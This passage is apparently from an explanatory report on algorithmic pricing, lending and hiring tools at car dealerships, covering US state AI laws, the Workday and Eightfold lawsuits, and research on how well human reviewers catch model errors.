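These laws mainly cover the price a customer pays, and may not cover what a dealer pays for a trade-in. A dealership could show everyone the same $24,000 price but offer $1,000 less for the trade-in of someone whose data suggests an urgent need to sell. That shopper would pay $1,000 more overall. An appraisal should therefore use facts about the trade-in, such as its mileage and damage, and leave out its owner's circumstances.

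For the same reason, having a manager approve each personalised figure isn't enough. A manager who sees only "$24,600" can't tell that the tool added $600 because the shopper visited the website nine times. The manager should approve the list of data the tool may use before anyone switches it on. The manager should also see the reason for any difference between a personalised figure and the advertised price.

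### Where the cash price ends and credit begins

Colorado's Act covers lending but not car sales. Software that sets a cash price usually falls outside it because a cash sale involves no credit. The Act can cover interest rates, down payment requirements and loan lengths because they are part of the price or conditions of borrowing.

The boundary is less clear when the dealer changes the car's price because of how the buyer will pay. Federal truth-in-lending law has a useful test, which is whether a cash buyer would pay the same charge. If a dealer charges cash buyers $24,000 for a car and buyers who need a loan $25,000, the extra $1,000 is a cost of credit, even though the contract lists it as part of the car's price. Colorado's Act does not adopt that test, but a regulator could reasonably apply the same reasoning to a tool that adds $1,000 for shoppers with poor credit.

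Even an ordinary cash price can affect the lender's decision. Suppose a finance company lends at most 120% of a car's value, which is $28,800 on a car worth $24,000. A buyer who needs $28,500 to cover the car, taxes and the unpaid balance on a trade-in qualifies. If the dealership's tool raises the price by $500, the buyer needs $29,000 and no longer qualifies. The finance company would truthfully give the size of the loan as its reason for refusal, and the buyer would have no way of knowing that the dealership's software had pushed it over the limit.

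## Hiring, pay and dismissal

When a dealership hires a salesperson, software is most likely to replace the manager's judgment at the ranking stage. If 200 people apply and the sales manager reads only the ten applications that the software ranks highest, the software has rejected the other 190. Some American laws on AI in employment stop applying when a manager weighs other information about an applicant, while others apply regardless of who makes the decision. Two lawsuits are testing whether companies that supply hiring software have legal obligations to the applicants it screens out.

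### From 200 applications to one offer

Selection can start before anyone applies. A dealership may pay a job site to show its advertisement to the people the site's software picks as most likely to respond. Others may never learn about the job, and the dealership has no record of them. The software's choice matters less if the dealership also posts the vacancy on its own website and a public job board.

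The 190 applicants below the top ten are still under consideration only if someone reads further down the list when the first ten disappoint. Otherwise tenth place is a cut-off, even if nobody at the dealership chose it and the manager believes the other applicants are still being considered. A rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence is also automatic, but the manager chose it and can explain it.

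Reading 200 applications at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, while reading only the ten ranked highest takes 50 minutes. A manager who doesn't have 17 hours could read the top ten and a random 20 of the rest, which adds 100 minutes. If 19 of the remaining 190 applicants deserved an interview, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Finding two or three would suggest that the ranking misses good applicants.

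The dealership might then ask candidates to record answers to set questions and have software score the recordings. If the manager watches only the high-scoring recordings, the software's scores determine which candidates are considered. A software score can also determine the outcome when it is one of several scores. Colorado's August 2026 draft rules included the case of an employer that gave an AI score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

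Software can have more influence than managers over who is hired, even when their scores have equal weight. Suppose two managers and the software each score candidates out of ten, and the dealership adds up the scores. Both managers give one candidate 8 and another 6, while the software gives the first 3 and the second 9. The second candidate gets the job by 21 points to 19, although both managers preferred the first. If managers score nearly everyone between 6 and 8, software that uses the whole scale will often outweigh them.

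A tool may recommend starting pay. If it does this by predicting the lowest pay each candidate would accept, people with fewer alternatives get worse terms, just as they do when a tool predicts the highest loan rate a buyer would accept. A manager who sees only the recommended figure can't detect this.

### An experiment with biased recommendations

A manager who reads every application may still follow the software's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants saw a job description and five candidates. Two were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and one was unqualified. Names and details such as membership of a student association indicated race. Participants chose three candidates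 to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate also had to reject a qualified one.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control the level of bias. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI showed no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

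Participants who took an implicit association test before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to pick those who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with words, in this case words about status.

The 90% figure may overstate what would happen at a dealership. The qualified candidates were equally strong, so participants gave up nothing by following the AI, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. But the figure could also be too low, because participants saw every candidate, unlike a manager who reads only the top ten of 200.

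Every round of this experiment would have met a policy that "a human makes every hiring decision". To have much effect, the policy must also state which applications a person reads and whether that person records a choice before seeing the software's recommendation. Participants chose evenly without AI, so hiding the recommendation at first is a promising safeguard, although the experiment did not test it. The dealership or its supplier also needs to test the ranking for bias, because managers can't be relied on to correct a biased ranking.

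Going back to decisions made by people alone would not guarantee fairness either. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), analysed about 80,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. They found that the dealership group AutoNation contacted applicants with distinctively white names 43% more often than those with distinctively Black names. The researchers recorded only who heard back, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from managers and how much from any software. It still shows that a car retailer should test its hiring results whether or not it uses AI.

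### Where employment laws draw the line

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule a conclusion that someone reached from other information. The equally weighted interview score would probably fall outside the law, even though it changed who got the job. The law would probably cover the ranking, because it was the only factor in rejecting the 190 applicants whose applications nobody read.

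An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If 80 women and 120 men apply and the top ten includes two women and eight men, the selection rates are 2.5% and 6.7%. The women's rate is 0.375 times the men's. Drawing ten names at random would produce two or fewer women about one time in six, so the results from one vacancy are weak evidence of bias. A supplier can get stronger evidence by combining results from many employers. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

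Few employers have published these audits. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer may conclude that its managers exercise enough discretion for the law not to cover its tools.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case in which a company had not complied. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Applicants rarely know that software screened them out, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers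 complied.

Illinois has a much lower threshold. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The Act applies even when a manager makes the final decision. A separate Illinois law requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a recorded interview.

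California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Examples include targeted job advertisements, résumé screening and the analysis of voice or facial expressions in interviews. The regulations permit these tools but apply the state's discrimination law to them, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results. The regulations apply even if a manager studies every application, although that review may keep a tool outside California's privacy rules on ADMT.

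Colorado's Act protects state residents who are employees or job applicants, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Showing a manager a ranked list triggers the presumption that the tool materially influenced the decision. The dealership might rebut it for the nine people whom the manager considered carefully and then rejected, but it has no evidence of careful consideration for the other 190.

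The August draft would also require the employer to tell those 190 people what roles the software and any reviewers played, give them specific reasons, and disclose the score if it determined the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that an employer could not use a tool whose supplier can't provide the reasons for an individual result.

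Under the same draft, rejected applicants could ask for a review by someone other than the original decision-maker, and the reviewer could not use AI. They could not demand that a person handle their application from the start. The employer would have 45 days to finish the review and, where possible, would have to delay the rejection until then. Fisher Phillips estimates that one request could hold a vacancy open for about two months. If 5% of the 190 asked, the dealership would have nine or ten files to review, so reading more applications at the start might cost less.

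Mills reports that Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

| Law | What brings a hiring tool under it | The 190 applications nobody reads | The ten that a manager studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Output that is the only factor, the heaviest factor, or overrules a person's conclusion | Probably covered | Covered only if the ranking outweighs everything else or overrules the manager |
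| Illinois: Human Rights Act | Use of AI in an employment decision | Covered | Covered |
| California: civil rights regulations | A system that makes or facilitates an employment decision | Covered | Covered |
| California: ADMT rules, from 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered, if the dealership is large enough | Not covered |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | An output that materially influences a decision | Covered | Probably not covered, if the dealership has records |

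### Performance scores, pay and dismissal

After hiring a salesperson, the dealership may use software to measure their performance. If the software calculates commission at a rate a manager has already agreed, it is only doing arithmetic, and the manager has made the decision. The software plays a larger role if it sets each person's bonus or flags people for dismissal.

Other tools can distort the performance score. Suppose two equally skilled salespeople each receive 80 sales leads a month. The lead-scoring software sends one of them shoppers who buy 15% of the time and the other shoppers who buy 10% of the time, so the first sells 12 cars and the second sells eight. If the performance software recommends dismissing anyone who sells fewer than 10, it will recommend dismissing the second salesperson because of the leads that person was sent. A manager who only confirms that the second salesperson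 sold eight cars won't notice the problem, so the manager also needs to see which leads each person received.

California's Senate Bill 947, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 30 September 2026, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of an automated system's output alone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples. The worker must receive written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

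This test requires the reviewer to have extra information as well as authority to disagree, but that information is useful only if it is independent. If the sales manager's evaluation repeats the monthly sales figures, it contains the same distortion as the score. An employer could also try to avoid the duty to corroborate the score by arguing that it was only a secondary factor. The dates of the documents may help settle that argument. A critical evaluation written the day after the software recommended dismissal is weaker evidence than one written three months earlier.

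Colorado's August draft would have made it harder to refuse a human review after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The law firm Ogletree Deakins thinks dismissals could meet that description. A long gap in income can do lasting harm, although an employer could argue that a dismissal is reversible because the salesperson can find another job.

### The case against Workday

Hiring software usually comes from an outside supplier. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, one of the largest suppliers, instead of the employers that had turned him down. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, often within minutes. Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent because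 they delegated screening to its software (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the first version of the case in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July she rejected the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims continue. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some candidates" and rejecting others. She was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated.

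Control is the hardest part of the theory, because an agent ordinarily acts under the control of whoever hired it, and Workday's customers can't inspect its proprietary rules. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the customer rarely uses it. Customers can switch off features, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang would exclude a supplier that only provides a database, because it doesn't favour one applicant over another. That distinction makes sense, and would also separate résumé tools that summarise from those that rank applicants.

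In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed a collective action, in which people aged 40 and over can choose to join the age claim. In her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she identified their common experience as having to compete "on unequal footing" because of Workday's allegedly discriminatory recommendations. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California's civil rights law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer is liable.

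Federal enforcement has weakened during the case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, can continue. Title VII, unlike ECOA, includes the disparate-impact rule in its text, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation.

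On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked to make their case a class action, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). They allege that Workday's AI reproduces past bias because Workday trains it on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If a tool did work this way, a dealership with mostly male salespeople might see it favour résumés that resembled theirs.

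Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argued that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

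Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself, because some people would have such a run even if the software were fair. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had those odds, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. With half those odds, about one in 48 would get none.

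Workday's comparison is also inconclusive. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail, so these reports can't rule out a difference in how often the two groups of employers rejected people. Measuring the software's effect requires comparing outcomes for similar applicants with and without it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include it.

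Workday also argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. If that argument succeeds, an applicant could sue the dealership instead, and the dealership would need records that show whether its manager read the application.

### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

Other plaintiffs rely on the FCRA, the federal law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking software to large employers, in a California state court. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes their claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* alleges that the company collects social media profiles, location data and internet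 activity that applicants never supplied, and gives them no real chance to dispute the result.

Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) sets out three conditions the plaintiffs must meet. Eightfold must be a consumer reporting agency, which is broadly a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to provide reports to others for a fee. Its output must be a consumer report, and an employer must use that report for employment purposes.

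The case moved to federal court, where in April Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. In a July brief, the latest reported step, Eightfold described itself as a software company and denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Where the data comes from could matter a lot. Software that reads only the résumés sent to a dealership looks like the dealership's own filing system, but adding information from social media makes it look more like a background check.

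If the plaintiffs win, the FCRA would cover similar tools even when a careful manager uses them. Under the Act, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a consumer report. Before rejecting someone "in whole or in part" because of the report, it must send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. A dealership that used such a report to rank 200 people might have to send copies to all 190 whom the manager never considered.

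Colorado's August draft would have let some employers use these federal notices to meet their state duties. In its example, an employer used AI and consumer report data to choose ten interviewees from 87 applicants, and its FCRA notices were enough once it added information about Colorado rights. Fisher Phillips warns that this works only if the supplier provides a consumer report, which many suppliers deny doing. A dealership whose supplier denies this, as Eightfold does, should prepare a separate Colorado notice.

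## Making the human review real

A person can review a loan application before the finance company refuses it, or after the applicant objects. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review applies to the second kind, but it is also a useful checklist for the first. A review can meet the definition and still miss mistakes, so a firm also needs to measure how many its reviewers catch. In several experiments, people who were free to reject a model's advice were poor at telling when it was wrong.

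### Colorado's definition, element by element

Under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, a person may ask for meaningful human review after an adverse outcome that a covered tool materially influenced. The attorney general's rules add detail in their human review provisions, which were Rule 7.7 in the August draft and became Rule 8.7 in October.

The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. If a finance company's analysts can approve loans only up to $25,000, none of them can properly review the refusal of a $30,000 loan. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also called for a reviewer who was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, whenever feasible. It barred upper management from steering the reviewer and required protection from retaliation. A bonus scheme could also influence reviewers. If analysts lose money when a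 loan they approved defaults, but lose nothing when they wrongly refuse one, they have a reason to confirm every refusal.

The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available. For a car loan, this includes payslips, the credit report and a letter confirming that the buyer has paid off a debt. Reading only the model's list of reasons does not meet this requirement.

The reviewer must also be trained. The August draft listed three subjects: accuracy and objectivity in decisions, the information the tool considers, and enough knowledge of the field to recognise when more evidence would help. For example, an analyst who knows that credit reports can lag behind a borrower's payments will ask about a loan that still shows as open but should have ended last month.

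The Act also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This is the hardest element to prove from a single decision, so the evidence has to come from the reviewer's work on many files, including some where the firm knows the model is wrong.

Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, and the categories of data and main factors behind it. The firm does not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. In the running example, the reviewer should know that the 14% estimate rested mainly on the buyer's debts and the size of the loan, and that the debt figure came from a credit report.

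Crenshaw objected in October that Rule 8.7 was more prescriptive than the statute. As the Chamber summarises it, the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the Act also has requirements on primary evidence and information about the tool, and it bans defaulting to the tool's output. The Chamber has a better case against the ban on using AI to assist in the review. The Act does not mention such a ban, but Staney reports that it is in the adopted text. The August version banned the use of ADMT in the review, a term that excludes tools used only to organise or summarise information. If the adopted ban has the same scope, a reviewer could still use software to find a payslip in a long file, but not to estimate the risk of default again.

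### What an applicant needs to make a challenge

According to Staney, the adopted rules give a firm 10 days to confirm receipt of a review request and 45 days to finish the review. A buyer who asks on 25 March 2027 should hear back by 4 April and get a decision by 9 May. The August draft required firms to suspend the outcome during the review where possible. That could help an employee facing dismissal, but a buyer who had been refused would still be without the car.

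Under the same draft, applicants could explain why they wanted a review and send new evidence. They could also obtain the specific personal data used in the decision, including the final score. Crenshaw wanted firms to disclose the underlying data but not the score, arguing that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. People could learn little about a model from one buyer's 14% score, although they might learn more from thousands of scores. The underlying data matters more for most challenges because it is what a buyer can correct.

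The data also has to be specific. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's summary of comments that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the department, gives the example of an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer instead discloses that it recorded four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Similarly, "debt payments" tells the car buyer very little, but a buyer who sees a list showing $600 a month, including $250 for a loan already paid off, knows what to challenge.

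The August draft had a helpful rule for such disputes. If the firm got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the applicant's statement that it was wrong would be enough. A lender with a credit report could argue that the report is a supporting document, so the buyer should still send proof that the loan is paid.

### When a firm may decline

The Act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven considerations: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the firm can reverse it, the value of checking the primary evidence, the firm's size and capacity, the cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. No single consideration was decisive, and the firm had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*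 (2026) reports that the adopted rules also specify when a company may decline a review.

A car lender would struggle to show that cost alone makes a review unreasonable. If an analyst costs $45 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $15, while the loan in the running example would earn almost $7,000 in interest at the buy rate. A small dealership has a stronger argument if its only finance manager made the original decision, though the general manager could probably do the review.

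A review can also be narrower than the applicant expects. In an example from the August draft, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the card's minimum, and confirms the refusal without examining anything else. This is sensible if the customer gives no reason to doubt the score, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence. It would also let a lender answer most challenges by confirming only that the applicant's score was below its cut-off.

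The draft treated a case differently if the tool lacked important information. The reviewer would then probably have to consider the applicant's new evidence, such as proof that a debt no longer exists, and decide whether it changed the outcome. Buyers therefore have a practical reason to say what the model got wrong instead of just asking for a second look.

PYMNTS adds that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the right to review can arise long after the sale. It probably applies when a lender repossesses a car on a model's recommendation. The borrower then has much more to lose than an applicant who was refused a loan.

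### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business that automates a decision under California's rules must choose either to let people opt out and use an alternative process or to let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Neither is required if a person was already meaningfully involved in the decision, because the rules then don't cover the software.

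An opt-out helps applicants who distrust the software before it judges them, while an appeal helps those who are rejected and suspect a mistake. The business will find it harder to predict how much work an opt-out creates. If 5% of 200 job applicants opt out, a dealership's manager has ten applications to read, but if half opt out, the manager has 100. The number of appeals can't exceed the number of people the software rejects, and many of those people won't appeal.

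Under one exception, a business does not have to offer either option for a hiring tool used solely to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A dealership relying on this exception needs evidence of both. The choice between the two options, like the rest of California's ADMT rules, will mainly affect employees and job applicants.

California also requires the business to give notice before it uses the tool. The notice must explain whether the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, what part a person plays and how the business will decide if someone opts out. If a dealership writes "a manager reviews every application" in this notice, that is a factual claim, and the dealership's own logs could show it to be false.

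### Whether people improve on a model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment with lenders that used an outside company's AI credit model. The researchers randomly gave some of the lenders a slider for adjusting the model's assessment up or down. On average, the lenders with the slider had better results, especially in cases where human knowledge could add the most to the model. The slider made their adjustments small and easy to record, unlike a choice between accepting and rejecting the model's advice.

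In the car-lending trial, the automated system got better results than the underwriters, but they worked without its estimate. Lenders in the slider experiment started from the model's output and added what they knew. Together the results suggest that people add most when they have information the model lacks, and little when they reprocess information it already has.

A broader review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), supports this. It combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. A lender whose model already predicts default better than its analysts do should not expect the analysts' judgment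 about the same data to improve the result.

Reviewers can catch a malfunctioning tool if they have other information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. A credit analyst is in a similar position only if they have documents such as a payslip and a payoff letter to compare with the score.

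### Whether people notice when the model is wrong

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, report an online experiment in which ordinary people used a risk model to help predict outcomes in lending and pretrial release, such as whether a borrower would repay. The researchers varied how they presented the model's estimate. Some participants made their own prediction first and then revised it, while others received explanations or feedback. Some arrangements improved performance, but participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the model or of their own predictions under any of them, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

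Those participants were not loan officers, so professionals might do better. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The hiring experiment with simulated recommendations found a similar effect.

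A model can also change how much weight people give to risk. In a later experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes* (2021), Green and Chen asked some participants to decide on government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk estimate made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they awarded by 8.3%. An analyst who sees "14%" in large type may similarly think less about what the buyer would gain from the loan. A private lender has more reason than a government aid programme to focus on default, so it may not regard this shift as a mistake, but it should know that the display can cause the shift.

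### Showing or withholding an uncertain estimate

A model is less reliable for some applicants than for others. If a lender can identify these applicants, it could hide the model's estimates for them to avoid misleading the analyst. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians it had done so, their accuracy recovered to 64%.

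The overall figure does not show that the kinds of mistakes changed. Clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A lending analyst might take "no estimate available" as a warning about the applicant. The screen should therefore show why the estimate is missing, for example because the applicant has too few past loans for the model to assess.

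*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, reached a different conclusion about uncertain cases. In their online fact-checking experiment, people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, with the AI's prediction visible. Most of the benefit came from automation, and showing the prediction added almost nothing.

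The two studies used different tasks, and neither involved car loans. Jabbour and colleagues also hid predictions they knew were inaccurate, whereas an uncertain prediction is often right. A lender could run its own trial by showing the estimate in a randomly chosen half of its uncertain cases. It could then compare the two groups' factual mistakes within a few months, and their defaults later.

### The objection that oversight protects bad models

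*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also let agencies adopt faulty or controversial tools on the assurance that a person will catch the errors. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person rather than those who chose the tool.

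Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine the justification and the evidence.

The argument is about governments, which can deny people benefits or freedom, but its main point also applies to lenders. If a model wrongly refuses 8% of applicants, adding an analyst who notices few of the errors mostly gives the lender a better answer to complaints. Oversight can work, though. The hotline workers caught errors, and the slider improved lending. The evidence supports a narrower rule that a firm should not count human review as a safeguard until it has tested that review on its own files.

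### Giving reviewers enough time

Suppose a finance company receives 400 applications a day and has two analysts who each work eight hours. Even without breaks, they have 2.4 minutes for each application, which is too little for a careful review.

At 15 minutes a file, the two analysts can review 64 applications a day. Giving all 400 files the same attention would take 100 hours and between 12 and 13 analysts. If the model recommends refusing 29% of applicants, reviewing only those 116 files would take 29 hours, so four analysts could do it. A company that wants to promise that a person decides every refusal has to hire two more analysts. With the two it has, it must choose 64 files, for example as follows:

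| Files a day | Which files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The 20 recommended approvals and 20 recommended refusals closest to the cut-off | One new fact could change the decision |
| 10 | Recommended refusals with conflicting or missing information | The model may have the facts wrong |
| 10 | Five approvals and five refusals drawn at random from the rest | They show how often the unreviewed decisions are wrong |
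| 4 | Refusals that applicants have challenged | The applicant may have evidence that nobody has seen |

Reviewing the first group needs some justification, since good and bad borrowers differ little near the cut-off. An analyst who only second-guesses the model in these cases will achieve little. But proof that a debt is paid might lower the estimated default risk by three percentage points. That would change the decision for a buyer at 14% but not for one at 30%.

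Under this plan, the software refuses 81 applicants a day without any review, and the company should not count those refusals as human decisions. The company can use the random sample to estimate how many of them rest on a factual error. Sampling five refusals a day gives 100 in a month of 20 working days. If analysts find factual errors behind eight of the 100, the best estimate is that six or seven of the 81 daily refusals have the same problem. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to twelve.

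The company should also set a daily limit for each analyst, in this case 32 files. When applications rise to 500, the extra files should wait or go through the automated process and be labeled as automated. Without a limit, the analysts will keep up by reading less of each file, and the records will still show that a person reviewed them.

### Recording a judgment before showing the estimate

The analyst first sees the application, the credit report and the supporting documents. The analyst enters a provisional decision and a reason, then sees the model's estimate and the main factors behind it, and may change the decision. The system keeps both versions.

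This order has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made 199 participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a lender should expect complaints from its analysts. However, in Green and Chen's first experiment, predicting first did not teach people when to trust the model.

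The analyst must also be unable to guess the recommendation. If the queue contains only recommended refusals, the analyst can guess it even when the estimate is hidden. The plan above mixes in 25 recommended approvals a day for this reason, as well as for the information they provide.

The two recorded decisions let the company see how the estimate affects its analysts. Suppose an analyst's first judgment differs from the model's recommendation in 60 of 300 files, and the analyst switches to the recommendation in 57 of them. The review then changes only three of the 300 decisions. The switches may be correct if the model is better, but then the company is paying for a review that has almost no effect. It should examine the 57 files before deciding whether to retrain the analyst or stop the review.

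### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A test file contains a planted error, so the company already knows the correct answer. One might list a paid-off loan among the buyer's debts, give monthly income as $2,300 when the payslip shows $3,200, or include another person's missed payments. Others should contain errors that make a risky applicant look safe. The company should use fictional applicants, tell analysts that some files are tests but not which ones, and make sure no test file can reach a dealer.

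If a reviewer catches 12 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. Thirty files are a small sample, so the reviewer's true rate may differ. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range for it, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of files and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 30, the centre is about 41% and the margin is 16.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. The company can conclude that this reviewer misses many errors, but it cannot tell whether the reviewer catches a quarter of them or more than half. If the reviewer had caught 120 of 300, the interval would narrow to between 35% and 46%.

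The same uncertainty affects comparisons between reviewers. If a colleague catches 17 of 30, the difference of five errors may be due to chance, since two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The company should not discipline anyone on that basis. It can combine all its analysts' results to judge the process and see which kinds of error they miss. If nearly everyone overlooks paid-off loans, showing the date of each debt's last update on the screen may help more than another training course.

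The test also needs files without errors. A reviewer who overturns every recommendation would catch all 30 planted errors but also reverse every sound decision, harming the company. If the reviewer with the 40% catch rate also changes 3 of 30 sound decisions, the company can compare the errors the review corrects with those it introduces.

Planted errors should be about as rare in the test as real errors are in ordinary work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but it also requires staying alert when nearly everything is in order. An analyst who reviews 32 files a day handles about 2,000 in a quarter. Planting errors in 30 of those files, or 1.5%, is a more realistic test than planting 30 in one afternoon.

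### Reading the override rate

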